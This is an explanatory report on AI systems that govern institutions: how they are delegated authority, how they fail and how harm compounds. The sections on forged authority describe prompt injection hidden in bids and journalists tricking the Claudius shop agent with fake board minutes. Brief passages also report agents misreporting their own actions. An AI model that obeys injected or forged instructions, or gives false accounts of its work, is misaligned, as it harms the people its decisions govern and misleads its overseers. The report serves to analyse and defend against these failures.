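# How AI Systems That Govern Institutions Fail, and How the Harm Compounds When One Is Compromised

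## What it means for an AI system to govern

A *governing system* is an AI system whose outputs take effect as decisions about other people's money, rights, duties or services. For example, a tax office may run a program that works out what each taxpayer owes and sends the bill. Programs that decide insurance claims or bank loans are also governing systems. The same tax office may run a chatbot that explains which expenses people can deduct. The chatbot is an *answering system* because its outputs go to the person who asked, who then decides what to do with them.

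The same technology can be used to assist people or to govern them. A language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, like the one behind ChatGPT) can explain benefit rules to a claimant and then decide the claim. An AI agent (a program that uses other software to carry out a series of steps towards a goal, with little supervision) can also do either. An agent that fills in a licence application at a shopkeeper's request works for the shopkeeper, whereas the system that grants or refuses the licence governs.

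### Degrees of delegated authority

*Delegated authority* means the decisions a system may make on an institution's behalf. It comes in degrees, and a claim for housing benefit is enough to show them:

1. Informing an official. The system gathers the claimant's records, or scores the claim for risk, and a caseworker decides.
2. Recommending. The system proposes an outcome, say refusal because of income, and the caseworker adopts the proposal or doesn't.
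3. Deciding subject to veto. The refusal goes out on Friday unless somebody stops it first.
4. Deciding and executing. The system refuses the claim and stops the payment. A human sees the file only if the claimant complains.
5. Setting the rules. The system chooses the income limit that settles every claim.

The biggest change comes when a system moves from recommending decisions to making them subject to veto, because its decisions then stand by default. A caseworker can ignore a recommendation without any effect on the claimant, but a pending decision takes effect unless the caseworker vetoes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that permission to act directly also changes the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences. Such permission also removes a chance to review the action beforehand.

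Writers on oversight often describe the same levels from the human's side. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms. A human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. Approvers start rubber-stamping when the volume of decisions rises, watchers become less vigilant over time, and bulk reviewers notice harm to an individual late.

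Setting the rules differs from the other four powers, and *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper about computer systems, explains the difference clearly. It describes a decision point by the options and information available and the criterion for judging the result. A "decider" is anything that maps the information to an option, whether it is a person, a static rule, a neural network or an agent. Who may *change* the decider is a separate question. A program can refuse a million claims under a limit set by parliament without being able to change that limit, while a program that rewrites the limit governs all the claims even if it never handles one.

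### Authority on paper and influence in practice

A system that informs or recommends is formally an answering system, because an official stands between its output and the claimant. When a caseworker approves every recommendation, however, the system decides in practice. The caseworker still holds the formal authority, signs the letters and answers for them, but has no effect on what they say.

A perfect approval rate proves nothing by itself, because a conscientious reviewer would also approve every recommendation if they were all correct. The reviewer's response to a wrong recommendation matters more, and it depends on ordinary conditions such as workload. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), quoting earlier work by Wagner and colleagues, says officials may lack the "time, context or skills" to judge the individual case. Some may also follow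 the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Sienicki and Sienicki add that reviewers must be able to refuse a recommendation in practice.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public algorithm register's entry on Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers. According to the entry, Avola decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The paper describes this assurance as comforting but shaky, because caseworkers may think the tool merely "implements the law" and so have little reason to doubt it.

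How readily people defer to automated recommendations varies a good deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have reached themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. But Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky found that they adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old ways. *Better Together?* (2025), one of the first randomised trials of such a tool in child protection, found that the algorithm complemented workers' judgment by helping them make sense of new information about families. Those workers often had little experience and high turnover, so they might have been expected simply to defer to the tool. The trial does not show how years of such support affect workers' own competence. The claim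 that "a human decides" can therefore be true, but it has to be checked case by case.

The law is mostly concerned with formal authority. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that standards of delegation, reason-giving and judicial review still assume a human official, while some AI systems have become centres of power in fact. One can accept the first claim without the second. Neither a signature nor a title is a reliable guide to who or what holds power in practice. Albania has given an AI system the rank of minister, but the rank alone doesn't determine what the system can do.

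### What counts as compromise

A governing system has a mandate, meaning the law, policy or contract that sets what it may decide and for what purpose. *Compromise* is any condition in which the system's decisions no longer follow its legitimate mandate. The cause can be an attacker, insiders who use the system for their own ends, the model's own behavior, or an honest mistake, such as a faulty rule.

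This sense of "compromised" is wider than the one in computer security, where the word suggests an intruder. It also covers more than a *jailbreak*, an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the wider sense is useful. Suppose a benefits program declines anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can read the rule, and it has not been tampered with, yet it may shut out women who took maternity leave. If the law forbids that discrimination, the system has been compromised since it began operating.

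The woman affected by the decision gets the same letter whether a programmer made a mistake or a criminal broke in, so the wide definition of "compromised" covers both. Its drawback is that it doesn't separate the causes, which matter a great deal once repairs begin, because correcting a rule will not remove an intruder. The definition excludes a system that faithfully applies a harsh but lawful rule, however much its subjects dislike the result.

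### How far delegation has gone

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The stated purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. The government will also assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the technology.

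The systems that federal bodies have actually launched are lower on the ladder. The first four agents, launched in May, cover procurement, tax audit, customer service and IT support. They mainly inform: The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them largely as help for staff, and the tax agent, for instance, improves data checking. The Cabinet AI Advisor goes a step further. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and legislation and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Formally it only recommends, but its recommendations concern the rules themselves, so a minister's habit of agreeing would matter far more than a caseworker's.

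In individual emirates, AI systems do decide and execute routine business. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences without waiting for the holder to ask, and that Ajman completed a trade-licence renewal through an agent in July. Dubai's electricity and water authority describes 16 of its 21 services as autonomous. These cases mostly give people something they want. WAM gives no example of an agent that refuses a claim or imposes a penalty, and it notes that other services are still in development.

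On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole programme, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90%. The wording of the main goal has also softened, and half of operations are now to shift to models "supported by" agentic AI. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as a way to manage government processes with little human intervention. That description covers what the platform allows, but not which decisions agents will make on it. Autonomous decision-making across half the government has therefore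 only been announced so far. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the firm Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but that trust and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

*Contestation* is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the national design guide from August includes a safeguard related to this. It tells agencies to get the customer's approval before an agent acts, to hand exceptional cases to an employee, and to let the customer object or make corrections. These are design rules, and it remains to be seen how they work for someone with a grievance.

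The United States has no single plan like the UAE's, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collects agencies' own reports of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total is a poor measure of delegation because it includes projects that have not started or have already ended, and it leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculates that nearly 60% of the projects whose stage is known are pilots or earlier. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the increase to fuller reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

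The inventory's closest measure of authority is the label "high-impact", which applies to 445 uses, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies must apply it when an AI output serves as "a principal basis for decisions" that significantly affect rights or safety, according to OMB's memo as quoted in the National Law Review. The previous administration's test was whether the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The new test depends more on formal authority and less on practical influence, so it can miss an AI whose recommendations a caseworker always approves. Brookings found that 32 uses lost their risk label between 2024 and 2025, including tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for decisions. Still, 85% of the flagged uses that Brookings could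 match across both years kept a label.

The high-impact label also covers different degrees of authority. One high-impact entry at Veterans Affairs summarises clinical data, which is informing. Another has "Automated Enforcement" in its title, which suggests execution. The inventory therefore shows that these uses exist and that agencies consider some of them important, but readers have to examine each system separately to find out how much authority it has.

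The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the main US public health insurance programmes. Its fraud prevention system runs about 250 models a day, and a team of roughly 500 people is responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to Jeneen Iwugo, the acting head of its anti-fraud centre, in FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* (2026). The models look for sudden jumps in billing, compare providers with their peers and assign risk scores. The system's documented role is to inform staff. CMS officials say they have no authority to deny a claim on such analytics alone, and *Medicare* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the results as leads for investigators. In May, Iwugo said CMS was testing AI that also recommends penalties to staff, as Government Executive's *Agency leader says AI is helping resource-strained workforce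 identify more fraud* (2026) reported.

Dividing four to five million daily claims among 500 people would give each person 8,000 to 10,000 a day. Across Medicare, staff manually review fewer than 1% of claims, so the models strongly influence where people look. In fiscal 2024, CMS suspended payments to 303 providers in fraud cases, and 137 of those suspensions were linked to the fraud prevention system, though GAO cautions that the count includes cases where the system's information may have contributed little.

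The same system also denies claims on its own, but it does this with simple rules, while its more sophisticated models only provide information. These rules, which Medicare calls "edits", are fixed checks that automatically reject a claim if, for example, it lacks a required field or combines services that providers may not bill together. They don't estimate whether anyone has committed fraud. CMS credits the edits inside the fraud system with stopping $207 million in improper payments in fiscal 2024.

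### Fixed rules and discretion

A Medicare edit gives the same answer to the same claim every time, because people exercised any judgement involved when they wrote the rule. Rystrøm and colleagues call this a hand-coded system and place it at one end of a typology that runs through glass-box and black-box models to general-purpose models and agents. Hand-coded systems move discretion from front-line officials into the software. That makes decisions easier to trace, but thousands of intersecting rules can be more than anyone can keep in mind, and even a clear rule can interact badly with real data, as the unemployment example shows.

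A language model in the same role must instead interpret its instructions. They might tell it to grant relief where repayment would cause serious hardship, leaving it to work out from a claimant's letter what "serious" means for that household. Human officials have always exercised this kind of discretion, and it has the same advantage here, since the model can respond to circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw. But two similar letters may get different answers, and an auditor cannot tell from the instructions what the model will do. Using a model also complicates the question of who may change the decider, because when the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, thousands of decisions may shift although nobody in the agency has edited a rule.

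The best-known disasters in automated public decisions, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, involved formulas and scores that predate today's language models, while the experiments that place an AI in public office use language models. Findings about one kind of system are easily applied too broadly to the other. Of the recent public-administration papers that Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed, 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Lessons from older formulas about how an institution handled a wrong output should carry over fairly well to language models, but lessons about why the output was wrong need to be tested on language models separately.

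## How a compromised governing system differs from a jailbroken chatbot

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot, for example by asking for lock-picking instructions as a scene in a novel, gets the output they wanted. Someone who loses her housing benefit through a fault in a governing system never chose to use the system, didn't want its output, and may not know that it exists. This table compares typical cases of the two failures.

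| | Jailbroken chatbot | Compromised governing system |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | The user, on purpose | An attacker, an insider, the model, or staff who made an honest mistake |
| Who suffers | Often nobody; sometimes the user or a third party | The people the decisions concern |
| Human act before the harm | Somebody must act on the answer | None, or a routine signature |
| Can the victim leave? | The user can; a third party can't | Rarely |
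| Who can notice | The user at once, and anyone who reads the conversation | Often nobody who sees one case at a time |
| Who must prove something | Whoever accuses the user | The person affected |
| What undoing it takes | Blocking the method, though the user keeps the answer | Finding, remaking and paying for every affected decision |

### Who causes the failure and who suffers

Jailbreaking a chatbot is deliberate. The user picks the forbidden output, tries prompts until one works, and knows when it has worked. A governing system, by contrast, can go wrong without anybody intending it. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, choices that look reasonable to each part of an organisation can combine to make it unsafe, even if nobody is malicious and the AI behaves as intended.

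Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple algorithm to pick out students who might be lying about their address. It gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how these neutral-looking criteria contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense", without objective justification, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. The algorithm only informed DUO's investigators, who decided whom to check, so it had the lowest level of delegated authority.

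Many jailbreaks harm nobody, as in the lock example. Some harm the user, for instance by producing instructions for self-harm, and some harm a third party, such as the target of a scam. A governing system's errors mainly harm the people it makes decisions about, although the public also loses money when the system pays claims it should have refused.

### What stands between the output and the harm

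New York City set up a chatbot called MyCity to help business owners deal with local rules. Rystrøm and colleagues recount that it wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody had jailbroken the chatbot, and this was an ordinary error. But no worker could lose a tip until an employer had read the answer, believed it and acted on it. An employer who knew the law or asked an accountant would have caught the error before it did any harm.

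When a model can act, its errors may take effect before a person has a chance to intervene. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, explain that once a model can use other software, a small misreading can alter a record or change someone's permissions instead of only producing wrong text. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies such failures and includes cases where people can see that something is going wrong but have no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect. If a benefits system can stop payments by itself, a claimant may first learn of an error when her payment doesn't arrive.

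A chatbot user who dislikes the answers can stop using it or switch to a competitor. A benefit claimant can't take her claim to a different welfare state, and giving up would only leave her without the benefit. Private governing systems fall in between, because a customer refused by one bank can apply to another, though this helps little if both banks use the same model. The target of a scam produced with a chatbot can't leave either, because she was never part of the conversation.

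### Who can notice, and who has to prove it

A jailbroken chatbot's conversation contains both the prompt and the forbidden answer, so a competent reader can usually see what happened. When a compromised system decides claims, each claimant sees only her own letter, and a wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one. She would have to know the rule well, or compare her letter with other people's, to suspect a problem. A claimant who is overpaid has little reason to complain.

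Errors in software can stay hidden in the same way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a case in which Lovable's coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out. Nobody noticed the error, and the faulty check went out in more than 170 apps.

The pattern in DUO's checks went unnoticed for over ten years. It emerged in 2023 when the broadcaster NOS and the investigative website Investico spoke to 32 lawyers who had defended students accused of lying about where they lived. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that 97% of the lawyers' 376 cases involved students with ethnic minority roots. The figure covers only students who had found a lawyer, so it may not hold for everyone DUO accused, but it led the education minister to call for a far-reaching investigation. The lawyers had handled about a dozen cases each on average, and any one of them might have attributed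 the pattern to the kind of client the practice attracted.

The burden of proof also differs. If a jailbreak leads to a crime, police and prosecutors have to build a case against the user. A governing system's decision generally stands until the affected person gets it changed. According to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023), DUO's inspectors would open a student's wardrobe to see whether it held enough clothes, check whether anyone had slept in the bed, and count the toothbrushes. They also visited in the daytime and during holidays, when students are usually out. A student who was at a lecture during a visit could therefore come under suspicion and have to disprove it.

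*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), from a research group led from the University of Toronto, gives three reasons why AI can make such proof harder. First, a court can cross-examine an official, but nobody can yet reliably confirm that the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning that produced its answer. Second, a system that makes millions of decisions makes far too many for people to review one by one. Third, trade secrets or contracts may keep the relevant records closed. The paper acknowledges that human caseworkers can be opaque too, but argues that the three obstacles together overwhelm appeals and audits designed for human officials.

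The Dutch case suggests another, more mundane obstacle. Informatiebeveiliging Nederland's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that the agency failed to evaluate how its algorithm was working. DUO used only three criteria, so technical opacity can't explain why the problem lasted so long.

### What undoing it takes

After a jailbreak, the developer can add a filter or train the model to resist the method. The user still has the answer, which matters much more if it is about explosives than if it is about locks.

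Correcting a governing system's rule protects only future claimants. The institution must also find the past decisions that relied on the faulty rule, redo them, pay what it owes and correct any records that other offices have copied. The records may be unreliable too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that misreported their own actions and notes that people and other programs may later rely on the false record these reports leave.

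DUO's algorithm scored more than 350,000 students. According to DataGuidance, the agency selected and checked about 21,500 of them between 2013 and 2022. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the agency accused almost 10,000 students of fraud. In 2024 the minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced a €61 million compensation plan, but the money can't undo the years in which students had to live on a smaller grant.

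### Nine thousand wrong decisions

A hypothetical example shows how the numbers grow. Suppose a benefits system makes 5,000 decisions a day and consults a policy document for the rules. Somebody inserts a false sentence into the document, stating that a certain training allowance counts as income. The sentence affects only claimants who receive the allowance, and it turns 2% of all decisions wrong. Nobody notices for 90 days. The number of wrong decisions is

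decisions per day × share affected × days until noticed = 5,000 × 0.02 × 90 = 9,000.

A single chatbot jailbreak, by comparison, leads to one bad conversation. People can post a working jailbreak online for thousands of others to reuse, but each new use takes another person who wants the output. The false sentence produces 100 wrong decisions every day with no further effort from anyone. This is a *correlated error*, meaning the same mistake made in many cases at once because they share one model, rule or data source.

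The formula assumes that the system decides claims every day. If it worked only on weekdays, 90 days would contain about 64 working days and the total would be about 6,400. The formula also counts each wrong decision once, although a single decision may stop a monthly payment for years, and it leaves out any errors that those decisions cause elsewhere.

An error that affects a small share of decisions can do more damage than one that affects them all, because it takes longer to find. If the false sentence had corrupted every decision, people would have been calling to complain all morning. If staff had shut the system down at the end of that first day, they would have had 5,000 wrong decisions to fix, fewer than the 9,000 from the narrower error.

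### Why tests of single outputs miss the problem

Developers commonly test for jailbreaks by sending a model a prompt and scoring the reply. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, tests one prompt at a time and does not cover agents. This method works well for finding failures that consist of a prompt and a forbidden answer, but it can miss jailbreaks in which the user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

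Most tests share this narrow focus. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

A pass rate also leaves out how often the situation arises. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After the correction, the estimated exposure was about one query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. The 9,000-decision formula makes the same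 kind of adjustment by multiplying the 2% failure rate by the number of claimants.

Testing outputs one at a time could miss the false sentence. Each refusal cites the official policy document and applies it correctly, so a reviewer who checks the refusal against that document will approve it. Unlike a jailbroken model, this model has followed its instructions, so training it to be more obedient would not help. A reviewer who decided the claims afresh from the law could find the error. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong decision. But the reviewer may take one or two wrong decisions in a hundred for ordinary mistakes, unless somebody asks whether they have the same cause.

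Reviewing students one at a time would not have exposed the problem at DUO, because each student received the score that the rules prescribed. Holstege and colleagues instead compared groups, using a program that sorts people into clusters and looks for clusters that a system treats very differently. In the 2014 data, the algorithm had labelled 50% of the students in one cluster "high risk", against 19% and 3% in the other two. Population statistics suggested that 41% of the students in the first cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. These background figures are estimates, because the researchers had no data on individual students' origins. They also caution that the program can't by itself establish unlawful discrimination, though it does show where to look.

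Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues extend this point from single systems to whole institutions. They use "sociopolitical risks" to mean threats to a society's capacity to form shared judgments and act on them through accountable institutions. Better training can address a single toxic output, but a million coherent, polite submissions to a public consultation can overwhelm the agency that has to read them, even if every one is acceptable. The benefits system, by contrast, made 9,000 decisions that looked right but were wrong.

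According to the paper, better-trained models would prevent some of these harms. Decisions would be easier to audit if models' stated reasoning matched their real reasoning, and models that refused to deceive would stop the most blatant abuses. But even a perfectly behaved model makes it easy to write a million submissions. The paper therefore proposes simulating entire institutions, with AI agents playing the public, to find out when the institutions break down. It notes that such simulations inherit the biases of the models they use, so researchers would have to check them against real data.

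*RADE* (2026) more modestly proposes end-to-end tests for systems already in use, on realistic cases that include the most serious ones. Its example is a router, which sends easy cases to a cheap model and difficult ones to a more careful process. A router can score well on average and still send the most serious cases to the cheap model.

### Hard cases

Some systems, such as a chatbot whose advice officials follow, don't fit neatly into either column of the table. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, had asked ChatGPT whether each project related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters, and they did not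 define DEI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. One project labeled DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that DOGE's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional. The staff acknowledged that they had not examined any applications (CBS News, *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*), and McMahon found no evidence of "any meaningful review" of ChatGPT's reasons (Miami Herald, *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million*). The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT, but McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026).

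ChatGPT was formally an answering system, and nobody jailbroke it. But for the scholars who lost their grants, it was much like a governing system. They hadn't chosen it and couldn't opt out, and some spent a year in court. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. A person still had to act on ChatGPT's output before it caused harm, but that step was little more than a formality. It is less clear how much ChatGPT decided. The Spokesman-Review describes staff using it to choose which grants to cancel, while CBS News describes it as helping them come up with reasons. If staff had already made up their minds, ChatGPT mainly helped them justify the cancellations.

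The distinction also blurs when a chatbot has very many users. If a chatbot gives a billion users the same bad advice and only one in a thousand follows it, a million people have acted on the error, over a hundred times the number of wrong decisions in the benefits example. The formula still works for an answering system, but it needs an extra factor for the share of users who act on what they read.

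The chatbot's errors may be just as hard to see. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared voting advice from four chatbots with that of established online voting guides. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The University of Amsterdam (2025) adds that some parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. A voter who saw a single answer would have had little reason to doubt it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that competitors can point out a biased newspaper's mistakes because they are public, while conversations with chatbots are private. Still, each voter could consult another guide or ignore the advice. A benefit claimant cannot opt out of a governing system's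 decision in this way. The chatbots' advice could also affect people who never used them, though, because everyone must live with the election result.

The distinction is hardest to defend when a jailbreak helps somebody build a weapon. If a chatbot helped a terrorist create a dangerous pathogen, one conversation could contribute to more deaths than even a very large number of wrong benefit decisions. The victims could not opt out, and nobody could undo the harm. Somebody would still have to obtain the materials and do the work, but that offers little protection against a determined and capable person. The worst outcome of a jailbroken chatbot can therefore be worse than that of a compromised governing system. Tests of single outputs suit this danger well, because one answer may be enough to cause the harm.

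Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, face a similar problem in classifying how people might lose control of AI. They grade each scenario by severity, which combines how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, or how difficult the harm is to stop. The pathogen is extreme in severity, whereas the false sentence in the policy document does less damage to each victim but continues until somebody finds it. To reduce the risk, they look at where people deploy a system, what it can affect and what it is allowed to do, all of which can change while the model stays the same. A jailbroken chatbot and a compromised governing system therefore differ in degree along several dimensions, and an institution can move a system along them by giving it more authority or by ceasing to check its answers.

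## Four ways a governing system can be compromised

Suppose a city uses an AI system to score bids for repairing school roofs, and the contract goes to the wrong firm. One way to sort the possible causes is by whose wishes the wrong decision serves.

| Route | Whose will the wrong decisions serve | How the wrong firm wins the roof contract |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule | Nobody's | The system compares some prices with sales tax and others without it |
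| Outside attack | An outsider's | A bidder forges a safety certificate, or hides instructions to the model in its bid |
| Capture | An insider's | An official writes criteria that only a friend's firm can meet |
| The model's own conduct | No person's; they follow tendencies the model learned in training | The model gives higher marks to bids written in a style like its own |

The question is about will rather than profit because a firm can profit from a faulty rule it did nothing to cause. The fourth route requires only that training has left the model with a tendency that pushes its decisions away from the mandate, whether or not the model wants anything.

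### Faulty rules

A faulty rule can compromise the system without anyone altering it after launch. The city sees complete records and scores that add up, and an auditor who only checks them against the rules will approve them, as in the benefits example. To find the tax error, someone must compare the rule with its purpose or notice that the winners nearly always come from the group whose prices leave out the tax. Several governments have made costly mistakes of this kind.

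A faulty rule can also turn into capture without any change to the software. If an official discovers the tax error and keeps quiet because it benefits friends, the wrong decisions serve that official's will from then on. Investigators could not detect this by inspecting the code, so they would have to find out what the official knew and when.

### Forged facts and forged authority

A system that decides about people has to accept information from them, such as applications, certificates and letters, so an outsider can often compromise it by falsifying these, without breaking in or changing its rules or model. When a firm falsifies documents in a bid for a city contract, for example, the city sees an ordinary bid from a registered firm and a well-argued score. Staff who watch for stolen passwords find nothing, because the firm was entitled to upload its documents.

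A forged safety certificate gives the system false information about a bid, and it usually affects only that bid. A forged memo from the procurement office that waives the safety requirement is more dangerous, because it appears to have the authority to change the rules. If the system stores the memo, it can distort the evaluation of every later bid, much as the false sentence in the benefits policy distorted decisions on claims.

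Human officials also receive forged papers, but a language model has an additional weakness because it receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. A sentence inside a bid can therefore work as an instruction, even if its formatting hides it from human readers. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Developers train models to ignore such sentences, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

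In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried using forged authority on an AI agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the startup Andon Labs had set up a small snack shop there, run by an agent called Claudius. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat, and was instructed to make a profit. Joanna Stern described the results for the Journal in an article that To Vima republished.

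The first version of Claudius followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, until it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity to demand that Claudius stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

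For the second round, Anthropic supplied a better model and added a supervisor, an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. At first, Claudius turned down requests for discounts. Then the reporter Katherine Long produced a PDF stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement", along with fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all profit-making. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

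The supervisor was meant to catch Claudius's mistakes, but it learned of the board's supposed decision from Claudius. A human manager with the same minutes might have called a board member. A second AI is a weak safeguard if it relies on the same documents as the first and cannot check them independently.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often such a forgery would succeed today. Anthropic had invited the journalists to break the system, and only snacks were at stake. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long record of conversations may have made Claudius lose track of its goals, and Anthropic's Logan Graham said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions customers use. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but a stronger model still needs some way to check whether a board meeting took place.

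An institution can reduce the danger by accepting rule changes only through a channel that the public can't write to, such as a register in which two named officials must sign each change. This would have blocked the fake minutes but would not stop a forged safety certificate, because bidders must be able to submit evidence. To catch a forged certificate, the system would have to check with the body that supposedly issued it.

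### Capture by insiders

*Capture* means that insiders or a faction control a governing system and use it for their own ends. They may alter the criteria, the data, the model's instructions or the model itself, and their normal work may include making such changes. The institution then sees an authorised change with a valid login and the right person's signature. Ordinary security is designed to keep unauthorised people out, and any warning about a suspicious change may go to the department that made it.

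Rules against unauthorised changes help only if insiders can't get around them. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because Grok's replies were public and often off topic. An insider who shifted a few tender scores by two points would attract much less attention.

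### Albania's AI minister

Albania planned to use an AI system to prevent corruption in public tenders, but the agency that built it later came under investigation for rigging tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister of state for artificial intelligence and promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible", as Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.

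Rama argued for Diella by saying that Albania is a "country of cousins", where everyone knows someone. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* recounts that the avatar told parliament it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts. The argument has some merit, because a program that scores every bid by the same criteria removes one opportunity for officials to award contracts to their cousins.

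But people still have to build and run the program. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and manages it, and the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, according to the Tirana Times.

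In December 2025 the country's special anti-corruption court put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest at the start of a wider case. According to IntelliNews, which cites an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders to favour a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. Prosecutors also suspect that an entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

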